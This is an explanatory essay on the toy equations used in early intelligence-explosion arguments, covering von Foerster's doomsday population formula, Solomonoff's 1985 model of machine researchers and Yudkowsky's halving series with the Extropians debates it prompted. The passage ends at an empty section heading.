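# Toy Equations in Early Arguments About an Intelligence Explosion

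## Background: growth equations and the people who used them

An intelligence explosion is fast growth in machine ability caused by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build one better still. People have disagreed since the middle of the twentieth century about whether this process would keep accelerating or die out, mostly arguing in words. Between 1985 and 2014, a handful of them also wrote equations, most of which fit on a line or two. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published one in 1985. Others appeared in emails and blog posts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom included one in a book.

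These toy equations are growth formulas with one to three variables. Their authors wrote them to show a mechanism and did not fit them to data, so they are unsuitable for predicting dates. They are useful because an author has to specify what is growing, what the growth depends on, and how strongly. Two people can agree that smarter machines will build smarter machines, yet one may expect slow growth and the other an explosion within three years, often only because they assume different values for a single exponent.

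### The argument in words

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its standard form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

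That passage contains no equation, and it leaves open how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to design. Good's words are therefore compatible with several patterns of growth. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, its successor adds a half, the next adds a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, as Good's premise requires, but ability never exceeds 2. If each machine is instead 10 percent better than the last and takes the same time to design, ability grows exponentially. If the design time also shrinks, growth is faster than exponential.

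*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) quotes Good and credits him with capturing the essence of the runaway. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, first gave the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would be fast by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, while humans can simulate the test in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and would create even more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale".

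Vinge also called the outcome "an exponential runaway". Mathematically, this does not match his phrase "still-shorter time scale", because an exponential has a fixed doubling time and a still-shorter time scale means that doubling times shrink. The mismatch hardly matters in an essay, but an author writing an equation has to choose between fixed and shrinking doubling times.

The same paper describes how the loop might fail. Vinge wrote that if brains computed far more than most people then believed, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further progress. This is a claim about the strength of the feedback, which Vinge again did not quantify.

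Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more able. Slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005), distinguish two speeds. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might argue about when it began. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. Much of the later algebra was an attempt to work out which to expect.

Much of the early argument about an intelligence explosion appeared online, within a small circle of people who knew one another's views. The Extropians mailing list opened in 1991 for people who wanted technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Its subscribers had agreed to keep the early posts private, so the public archives begin only in the second half of the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who posted there as a teenager, later founded SL4, a list for people already at ease with the strangest ideas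 about the future (the name is short for "shock level four"). In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote at length, and in 2009 those essays moved to a new community site, LessWrong. None of these places had referees, so someone could post an equation to make a point in an argument and have objections to it by the next morning.

### One equation and its exponent

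A single equation will serve to compare most of the formulas:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is machine ability, scaled so that x = 1 at the start, and dx/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k scales that speed. The growth exponent p measures how strongly present ability feeds back into further growth.

If human researchers do all the work, and their number and skill stay constant, machine ability doesn't contribute to its own growth. Then p = 0 and x = 1 + k·t, a straight line. If machines do the research instead, and a machine twice as able makes progress twice as fast, then p = 1 and x grows exponentially as e^(k·t), doubling every 0.693/k years. With k = 0.347 a year, x doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip.

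Above p = 1, doubling the ability more than doubles the speed of progress. At p = 2 it quadruples it. To see what follows, divide both sides of the equation by x^p and integrate from the start to time t:

(1 − x^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = k·t

As x grows, the term x^(1−p) shrinks towards zero, because its exponent is negative. The left side can therefore never exceed 1/(p − 1), however large x becomes. The right side just keeps rising with the clock. It reaches that ceiling at

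t* = 1 / (k(p − 1))

and x goes to infinity as t approaches t*. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and growth of this kind is hyperbolic. With k = 0.347, an exponent of 2 gives a blow-up after about 2.9 years, and an exponent of 1.1 gives one after about 29.

At p = 2, an infinite number of doublings fits into 2.9 years because each takes half as long as the one before it. The first takes 1.44 years, the next 0.72, and the next 0.36. At p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 1.93 years and each later one takes about 93 percent as long as the one before it. That speed-up would be hard to notice from one doubling to the next, but it is enough to make the total time finite.

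The table gives x for five exponents, all with k = 0.347.

| Years | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.05 | 3.3 |
| 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 35 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 32 | 71 | past t* |
| 20 | 7.9 | 20 | 1,030 | 139,000 | past t* |
| 28 | 10.7 | 34 | 16,600 | 3 × 10^15 | past t* |

The column for p = 0.5 shows a case of real recursive self-improvement. The machines help to build better machines, and ability grows faster than linearly. But each doubling takes longer than the last, and nobody would call the result an explosion. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends much less on whether the loop exists than on how much further improvement a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself, which people in this debate call the returns to reinvestment.

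Observation was little help in determining p, as the columns for 1 and 1.1 show. Their values differ by less than 3 percent after two years, which is too little for any test of machine ability to detect, but by a factor of more than a hundred after twenty.

### The population equation of 1960

Human population growth was already a famous real example of hyperbolic growth. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

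Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate. People form coalitions against nature, so a larger population can find better ways to feed and protect itself, and growth per head rises with numbers. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve, where t is the calendar year:

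N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the underlying growth law as dN/dt = a·N^(1+k), where k is an exponent unrelated to the pace constant above. The best-fit k is about 1, so the growth exponent in the notation used here is about 2, and each doubling takes roughly half the time left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

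The curve fit the population estimates well, with an average deviation of about 7 percent over two millennia. The three researchers calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population evidence of his own day, could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the small print gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

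That Friday has now passed. The formula gives about 96 billion people for the start of 2025. The United Nations estimate for that year is 8.2 billion, according to Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026). Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that UN demographers now expect the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts the point at which population stopped following the formula at around 1993, while Willms has population still ahead of it in 1994. The two accounts nearly agree, since the formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, very close to the real number. But the growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, as Shendruk points out, at a little over 2 percent a year. The formula requires the rate to keep rising, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.1 percent in 1980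 and 3.7 percent in 2000.

Actual population was above the curve in 1960 and stayed above it for decades, which hid the equation's failure. It was still above the curve in 1987, when one of the follow-ups to the article listed by the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby appeared under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone who checked the head count that year would have judged the equation a success, although growth had been slowing for about twenty years.

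Cohen's diagnosis is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the equation, which has no term for the birth rate. It is a little unfair to the article, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen to roughly that level, which made the formula fail.

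### What the infinity means

Fitting past data tests an equation only under past conditions. For most of those two thousand years, food supply and disease limited population, while larger populations produced more inventions, which helped more people survive. Contraception, schooling and city life had little effect, so a formula could omit them and still fit the data, but they later mattered a great deal. Any growth equation may omit factors that become important once the thing it describes grows beyond the range of the data. The risk is greatest for a hyperbolic equation, because its predictions leave that range soonest.

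The population formula was accurate to a few percent in the middle of its range, but it failed for the distant past as well as the future. Von Foerster and his colleagues ran it backwards for fun and calculated that the first human, the point where N = 1, lived about 200 billion years ago, which is more than ten times the age of the universe.

Almost nobody has taken the infinities in these equations literally. Within weeks of von Foerster's article, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told readers that he did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for a warning. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also reads von Foerster's article as tongue-in-cheek. Writing about technology, Vinge explained the borrowed word "singularity" as a place where some regularity breaks down, not "necessarily a place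 where anything becomes infinite". Sandberg writes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that "few, if any" find infinite progress plausible.

A singularity at t* means that if k and p stay as they are, x will pass every finite level before t*. Nothing physical can do that, so before t* either k or p must change, or some factor missing from the equation must slow the growth. The equation doesn't determine which of these will happen, or how large x will be when it does.

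The objection that "nothing grows for ever" is therefore weaker against a hyperbolic model than it sounds. With p = 2 and k = 0.347, ability reaches a thousand times its starting level about one day before the blow-up, so a proof that physics forbids anything beyond a thousandfold would rule out only the last day of predicted growth. When p is closer to 1, the blow-up date can also make large gains seem further off than they are. With p = 1.1 and the same k, the blow-up is 29 years away, but the thousandfold gain arrives after 14 years, compared with 20 for a plain exponential.

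The useful question about any of these curves is how far growth will keep following it. The doomsday formula fit two thousand years of human population data well. When *Science* printed the formula, there were about 3 billion people. Actual population fell below the curve at about 5.7 billion, before the population had doubled.

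## Solomonoff's 1985 model of money, computers and researchers

Von Foerster's equation describes a population that speeds up its own growth. Twenty-five years later, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote an equation with almost the same exponent for the population of researchers who make computers cheaper. He assumed that most of them would eventually be computers. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls the result "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of a technological singularity.

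Solomonoff had attended the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where artificial intelligence got its name. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to shorter explanations of the data. He spent most of his career outside universities, and from 1970 he ran a one-man company, Oxbridge Research. Grace Solomonoff (2026) recalls in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that, as a student, he called for a conference on the possibilities and dangers of thinking machines and nobody replied.

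The 1985 essay sets out seven milestones, lettered A to G. A was the Dartmouth workshop. B was a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff considered the main bottleneck. He thought it might take 1 to 50 years, and most likely 2 to 25. Within another five or ten years, he expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself (C) and one that could read almost any English text (D). A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science (E) would follow a few years later. The 2-to-25-year range for B puts E between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s.

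F was a machine as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, and G was many times more capable. Getting from E to F mostly required buying hardware. Training the first human-level machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second one would be cheap, so ten thousand copies could be running within about ten years. The equations describe how those copies would affect the price of computers.

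### The two equations

Let c be the effective size of the computer science community, including both humans and machines, in units where the human community is 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Let R be yearly spending on machine researchers, in units where R = 1 buys machines equivalent to the whole human community at starting prices.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

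In the first equation, each year's spending on computers adds R·x to the research community, and the same spending adds more as computers get cheaper. In the second equation, the percentage growth rate of x, computing power per dollar, is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, A, from past experience. He assumed that human researchers alone (c = 1) doubled x about every four years, which gives A = ln 2 / 4 = 0.1733 a year. Once the machines match the humans and c reaches 2, the doubling time falls to two years.

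To combine the two, start with the second. The derivative of ln x is (dx/dt)/x, so

dx/dt = A·c·x

The first equation rearranges to x = (dc/dt)/R. Putting that in place of x on the right-hand side gives

dx/dt = (A/R)·c·dc/dt

The right-hand side is now the derivative of (A/2R)·c². Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

x = 1 + (A/2R)·(c² − 1)

and substituting this into dc/dt = R·x produces Solomonoff's combined equation:

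dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the equation becomes dc/dt ≈ (A/2)·c². This is the general growth equation with an exponent of 2, so c reaches infinity in finite time. The square, which appears in neither of the original equations, comes from the feedback between them, since a larger community cuts prices faster and lower prices enlarge the community faster. The exponent also depends on which quantity is tracked. In the same model, computing power per dollar eventually grows with an exponent of 1.5 and becomes infinite at the same time as c.

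### How long it takes

Solomonoff reported that c becomes infinite for any positive R, however small, and gave the waiting time for three values. Sandberg repeats those times unchanged. They are slightly wrong. The equation has an exact solution, which for R above A/2 is

T = arctan(b) / (b·A/2), where b = √(2R/A − 1)

For smaller R, replace the arctangent with the hyperbolic arctangent and b with √(1 − 2R/A).

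| Spending R | Years to infinity, Solomonoff | Years to infinity, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Each of Solomonoff's times is a little over a month too long. Solving the equation by computer in steps of a hundredth of a year, and stopping when the numbers get enormous, produces an error of about that size, though he didn't describe his method. The difference doesn't affect his argument.

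The wait depends only weakly on the budget. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper until even a small budget buys many machines. Below R = 0.01, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time prices take to fall tenfold at the ordinary human pace.

The feedback matters much more, but only later. If R = 0.1 and machine researchers contribute nothing to making computing cheaper, x goes on doubling every four years and the community doubles in 5.8 years, compared with 5.3 with the feedback. An observer would have trouble telling these two cases apart. But the community takes almost 30 years to grow a hundredfold without the feedback, and 10.9 years with it.

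### Ten thousand machines for 100 million dollars

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's creative computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand by 2025, to 100 million dollars for all ten thousand, or 10,000 dollars each. He used 2025 as the starting point of the equation. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and the equation reaches infinity about 11 years later, in 2036.

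Solomonoff's example is slightly ambiguous because he wrote that the 100 million "would put us at t = 0". If that means someone has already bought the ten thousand machines, the community starts at 2, the humans plus an equal number of machines, and the model reaches infinity after about 8.4 years. His figure of 11 years is right only if the 100 million is the price of the machines and no one has started buying them.

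Computing got cheaper much faster than Solomonoff assumed. His four-year doubling time is equivalent to growth of 19 percent a year, but economist William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001) found that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year between 1940 and 2001. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* breaks that result down by decade, showing growth of less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 percent after 1980. Solomonoff's 1985 figure was therefore a cautious estimate based on the previous two decades, made just as growth sped up. At 55 percent a year, the thousandfold improvement takes 16 years instead of 40.

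The recent pace is similar to the long-run average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the doubling time is 1.7 years instead of the four Solomonoff used, and R is still 0.1, his equation reaches infinity in 6.1 years.

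His price for 2025 was still about right. An investigation published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. This is a rough judgement about hardware only. At the average price of AI chips sold in late 2025, that much 16-bit computing costs about 11,000 dollars. Solomonoff's 10,000 dollars in 1985 would be about 30,000 in today's money.

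Solomonoff's prediction for 2025 succeeded because two large errors cancelled out. The fastest computer of 1985, the Cray X-MP, cost about 15 million dollars and performed 800 million operations a second. Reaching 10^15 operations a second with Crays would have cost nearly 5 trillion dollars, even after allowing for their greater numerical precision. The parallel machines Solomonoff had in mind might have been cheaper, but his figure of ten million dollars was still far too low. The price then fell much faster than he expected, which made up the difference. His success is therefore poor evidence for the equations.

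### What the model takes for granted

Solomonoff's model assumes a constant budget, but in reality people spent more as prices fell and the machines became useful. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier systems grows 3.5-fold a year. Its sales estimates for AI chips add up to about 196 billion dollars for 2025, nearly 20,000 times the budget in Solomonoff's example. Most of those chips are not used for research on computers, and the equation applies only once a machine is as good as a human computer scientist. If such machines existed at 11,000 dollars each and the whole sum were spent on them, R would be about 1,700 and the equation would reach infinity in less than seven weeks.

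The equation leaves out construction time, although a large data centre takes about two years to build. Money spent today immediately buys a working researcher, whose ideas immediately lower prices. The omission hardly matters when the community takes years to double, but it matters a great deal near the infinity. Ord, whose version of the model is described below, finds that such delays can rule out the infinity. In the model, machines also never wear out and use no electricity.

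The second equation contains no diminishing returns. Twice as many researchers always make twice as much progress, and the thousandth doubling of price-performance is as easy as the first. To see how much depends on this, replace the second equation with

d(ln x)/dt = A·c^λ·x^(−β)

Here λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, which economists call stepping on toes. β is above zero if each improvement is harder to find than the last, which they call fishing out. Solomonoff's case is λ = 1 and β = 0. The same steps as before show that, for a large community, c grows with an exponent of (1 + λ)/(1 + β), which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. If λ = 1, the model still produces an infinity as long as each doubling of computing power per dollar takes less than twice as much research as the previous one. His conclusion can therefore hold with some diminishing returns, but his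 dates assume there are none.

Past prices give a partial test of the second equation. If it were exactly right, a growing workforce would have made prices fall faster and faster. Nordhaus's rates do rise after 1980, but Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the fall in computing costs has slowed since the mid-2010s. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that keeping up Moore's law has taken increasing amounts of labour and capital. More researchers and slower progress are hard to reconcile with a constant A and no diminishing returns.

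The model also assumes that research capacity grows with hardware. It counts ten thousand copies of one machine as ten thousand computer scientists, though the copies start with the same memory and presumably the same blind spots. Solomonoff worried instead that such a count was too low. In afterthoughts to the essay, he wrote that multiplying a machine's capacity by n should multiply its scientific output by much more than n. His motto for these afterthoughts was that two experts in one head are better than two in one room. Two human scientists exchange ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, and have poor access to each other's wordless concepts. The parts of a single large machine would not have this problem.

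In the modified equation, this means that λ is above 1, which pushes the growth exponent above 2. Solomonoff concluded only that he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the whole community. He also thought he might have set the 1985 cost of human-level hardware too low, by a factor of 3 to 10. If the cost halves every four years, as he assumed, this correction delays everything by 6 to 13 years. He expected the two corrections to partly offset each other.

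### "Infinity is a bit high"

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors, integrated circuits and then large-scale integration. He could see candidate technologies for several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but for progress beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

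Solomonoff claimed much less than the equation predicts. "Though infinity is a bit high," he wrote, the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years, which would be Milestone G. In the equation, c passes 100 about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then, computing power per dollar has risen almost 9,000-fold since the start, on top of the thousandfold rise between 1985 and 2025. The combined increase is nearly seven orders of magnitude, which is a lot to expect from technologies "on the horizon".

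The community could still grow a hundredfold if computers stopped getting cheaper, provided they were already cheap enough. If hardware progress stopped after a thousandfold improvement, the ten million dollars a year would keep buying machines at the new low price, and c would pass 100 after 11.3 years instead of 10.9. If progress stopped after a hundredfold improvement, c would take about 19 years to pass 100.

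To illustrate the effect such a community would have, he listed a century of discoveries, from relativity and automobiles to fission power and large computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in one year.

### The version people remember

Later writers usually describe a simpler model. In Ord's version, AI takes over the work of sustaining Moore's law. Each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years. The philosopher David Chalmers had already credited Solomonoff with this "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010), where he also quoted a series of halving times that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Chalmers mentioned the rapidly growing population of AI researchers only in a footnote.

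That population is the variable c in Solomonoff's equation. In the series, better technology speeds up every existing researcher at once, at no cost, whereas in the 1985 model cheaper computing has no effect on the community until somebody buys more of it, and machines already bought get no faster. The series also leaves out the humans. In the 1985 model they do most of the research at the start, which is why even a tiny budget eventually leads to an explosion.

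The table gives the time for each successive doubling, of the research community in Solomonoff's model and of computing speed in Ord's series.

| Doubling | R = 1 | R = 0.1 | R = 0.01 | Ord's series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 years | 5.3 years | 15.1 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Third | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Total to infinity | 4.5 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 4 |

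By the fourth doubling in Solomonoff's model, the budget barely matters, and from then on each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The series describes that last stretch fairly well, which is enough for Ord's purpose of studying how long each turn of the loop takes. But most of the time passes earlier. With R = 0.01, the first doubling alone takes 15 of the 21 years, and during those years the doubling times depend mainly on how much people are willing to spend.

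## Yudkowsky's halving series and the 1998 Extropians debate

The halving times that Chalmers quoted come from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky put on his website in 1996. He started with an ordinary fact about chips and reworded it in steps until it led to infinity. In the short version, computing speed doubles "every two years", then "every two years of work", then "every two subjective years of work". Papworth (2005) quoted this version on a blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

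The first phrase describes the chip industry. In the second, Yudkowsky attributes the doubling to researchers' work, so the two years become an amount of labour. In the third, he measures that labour in the researcher's subjective time. An AI that thinks twice as fast as a person does two subjective years of research in one calendar year.

Once AI systems as good as human researchers take over chip design, this gives the halving series of two years, one year and six months. In a longer version of the passage, Yudkowsky stopped there and wrote that computing power goes to infinity six months later. His arithmetic is right, because the remaining doublings take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, which add up to six months. The whole series is

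2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

To write the same idea as an equation, let V be the speed of the machines, with V = 1 for human speed, and let s be subjective time. By their own clock the machines see ordinary exponential growth, dV/ds = k·V, with k = 0.347 as before. But they live through V subjective years in each calendar year, so ds/dt = V. Multiplying the two gives

dV/dt = k·V²

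This is the general growth equation with an exponent of 2, which reaches infinity after about 2.9 years at this value of k.

The series takes longer because its machines work at human speed for the whole first two years and get no benefit from the faster chips they are designing until the doubling is complete. In the equation, the machines use each improvement as soon as they find it, so they speed up along the way and finish the first doubling in 1.44 years. Every later doubling is shorter than the corresponding one in the series by the same proportion.

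The waiting time therefore depends on how often the machines upgrade. If each upgrade multiplies their speed by g, the total wait is 2·log₂(g) / (1 − 1/g) years.

| Speed-up at each upgrade | Years to first upgrade | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0 | 2.9 |
| 10 percent | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Twofold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Tenfold | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Hundredfold | 13.3 | 13.4 |

Every row ends in infinity because the time between upgrades keeps shrinking towards zero. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements are. Suppose that after each round of research a factory needs three months to make the new chips, and that faster thinking can't shorten this. After four years the machines are four times as fast as people. Growth is still explosive, because after ten years they are almost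 17 million times as fast and are doubling their speed about every three months.

### Objections from November 1996

Yudkowsky was already using the argument on the Extropians list in November 1996, under the name "recursive Moore's Law". Hanson (1996) replied briefly that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

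William Kitchen (1996) dismissed Hanson's first point, arguing that speed alone is enough if the machines are already as intelligent as people. But he thought the second point was serious, because computers were already speeding up their own development. Chip designers used simulators, automatic wire-routing programs and layout-checking software, all of which ran better on each new generation of machines. The number of designers had also risen considerably. Yudkowsky had treated the two-year doubling as the product of a constant amount of human thought, but that amount had been growing all along. Kitchen expected AI researchers to produce a curve much like the existing one, with a constant but possibly shorter doubling time.

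Eugene Leitl, another poster, doubted that computer power was doubling steadily. Leitl (1996) pointed out that chips were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. He expected computer power to jump when machines with many processors became common, but thought manufacturers would then reach a limit on how finely they could etch silicon and have to wait for nanotechnology.

### The exchange of September 1998

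Two years later Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's idea. He had published his own economic analysis, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), that June, and he wanted people to examine one claim closely instead of discussing many. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and anyone could join in on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge was unwilling to defend a particular speed, so Hanson looked for someone who would.

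On 17 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth". He asked which other cases of growing intelligence Yudkowsky would accept as comparisons, and suggested the evolution of life, the growth of cities, scientific progress and advances in hardware. If none of them was relevant, he wanted a concise statement of the theory. Yudkowsky (1998) rejected all the comparisons and wrote that "the argument from Moore's Law is specious" unless it comes from a computing researcher who can describe exactly how to reach a given level of performance.

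Hanson wrote the next day that to make a technical argument, Yudkowsky had to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" precisely. He proposed measuring a thinker's intelligence by the income it could earn from solving real problems. He had skimmed many of Yudkowsky's web pages and found anything like an analysis of speed only in "Staring into the Singularity". Half an hour later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quoted the passage with the halving series and called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

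He then asked what determines the pace of hardware progress in the argument, and saw two possible readings. On the first, hardware improves in proportion to humanity's total computing power, including brains. But for most of history the human population grew enormously while computer hardware did not improve. Humanity had also tripled since 1930, and the doubling time of hardware had not shortened to match.

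On the other reading, only the thinking that goes into hardware research counts. Hanson replied that the doubling time had not fallen in proportion to the number of researchers over the previous half-century, and asked whether anyone had figures. Figures that economists later collected support him. He also argued that putting crowds of people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved little, and that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would not halve the doubling time.

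This second reading fits the passage better, since Yudkowsky wrote about scientists and technicians who are themselves computers. He could also have replied that Hanson's last example is about the number of researchers, while the halving series is about their speed. One person thinking twice as fast avoids the duplicated work that can occur when two people work side by side, but may still have to wait for an experiment or a factory.

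Hanson's historical evidence is harder to avoid. If an industry employs more and more researchers and its products improve at the same rate, each doubling must be taking more work than the last. Speed does not help with that, because a fast researcher faces the same harder problems. Suppose each doubling takes q times as much work as the one before. The halving series then becomes

2 + 2·(q/2) + 2·(q/2)² + … = 2 / (1 − q/2) years

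The total is the original four years when q = 1, eight years when q = 1.5, and forty years when q = 1.9. At q = 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

So the objection depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If the research workforce had been growing by 10 percent a year while computing speed doubled every two years, q would be 1.21, and the series would still reach infinity, after about five years instead of four. Hanson showed that Yudkowsky had left out something important, but an explosion is still possible even if doubling times had stayed steady only while the workforce grew.

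Damien Sullivan, a Caltech student who had also commented on Vinge's idea, objected to Yudkowsky's claim, in the longer version of the passage, that past progress came from "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan (1998) pointed out, as Kitchen had, that engineers use one chip to design the next. He doubted that anyone could build current chips in two years without the previous generation, or perhaps at all. He also disliked comparing the world's total computing power with its total brainpower, because most of what a brain does, such as seeing, understanding speech and surviving office politics, has nothing to do with chip design. He suggested instead comparing the thought an Intel engineer can give to a design with the power of the computer on the engineer's desk.

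Sullivan described a sequence in which paper frees the brain from remembering and computers free it from checking complicated scenarios. For Sullivan, the obvious next step was for the machine to come up with the ideas too. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" Sullivan asked. "I don't see why."

In the notation used here, Sullivan was asking why p should be above 1. The loop had been running for decades with a fairly constant doubling time, so the past looked like p = 1. But as long as people do part of the work, they limit the pace of the whole. If computers do half of a design job instantly, the job takes half as long, and faster computers cannot shorten it further. A loop with people in it could therefore look exponential even if it would speed up sharply without them. Sullivan's objection removes the historical support for the halving series but does not show that the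 series is wrong.

### An illustration or a lower bound

Yudkowsky answered less than three hours after Hanson's message. He wrote that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback, was never meant as a technical argument, and wasn't even a plausible scenario. He added that nothing justified assuming that the old doubling time would continue forever, or that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones.

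Yudkowsky still thought the scenario was useful as a "least-case argument". It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed, all of which he expected to make progress faster. He argued that once machines can affect the speed of progress, people should stop assuming it will follow the pace they are used to.

His own estimates were far more extreme than the series. He thought that with the computing power of one human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He gave no calculation for either figure and said he was relying on others for what nanotechnology could do.

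Hanson replied that a lower bound needs defending too. He and Sullivan had given reasons to think the scenario was much too optimistic in other respects, and Yudkowsky had not answered them. Hanson was right about the logic, because leaving out things that would speed progress up gives a lower bound only if the model includes everything that would slow it down. Yudkowsky's series left out smarter machines and nanotechnology, but it also left out factories, experiments and any rise in the difficulty of research, so his result could be too slow or too fast.

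Hanson also asked whether anyone other than Yudkowsky found Yudkowsky's earlier posts persuasive as a technical analysis of timing. In his last message that day, Yudkowsky refused to supply such an analysis. He wrote that such equations had never predicted the course of the human race, so it was absurd to extend them to superintelligence. He said he could have made up a graph from past trends, but he would not dress his rough models in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear".

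This has some merit, because a curve drawn from guesses can look far more reliable than the guesses themselves. But Hanson had asked for definitions as well as numbers, and a rough model can define its terms. Predicting a singularity between one hour and one year after an event is also already a quantitative claim.

### Snaps and bottlenecks

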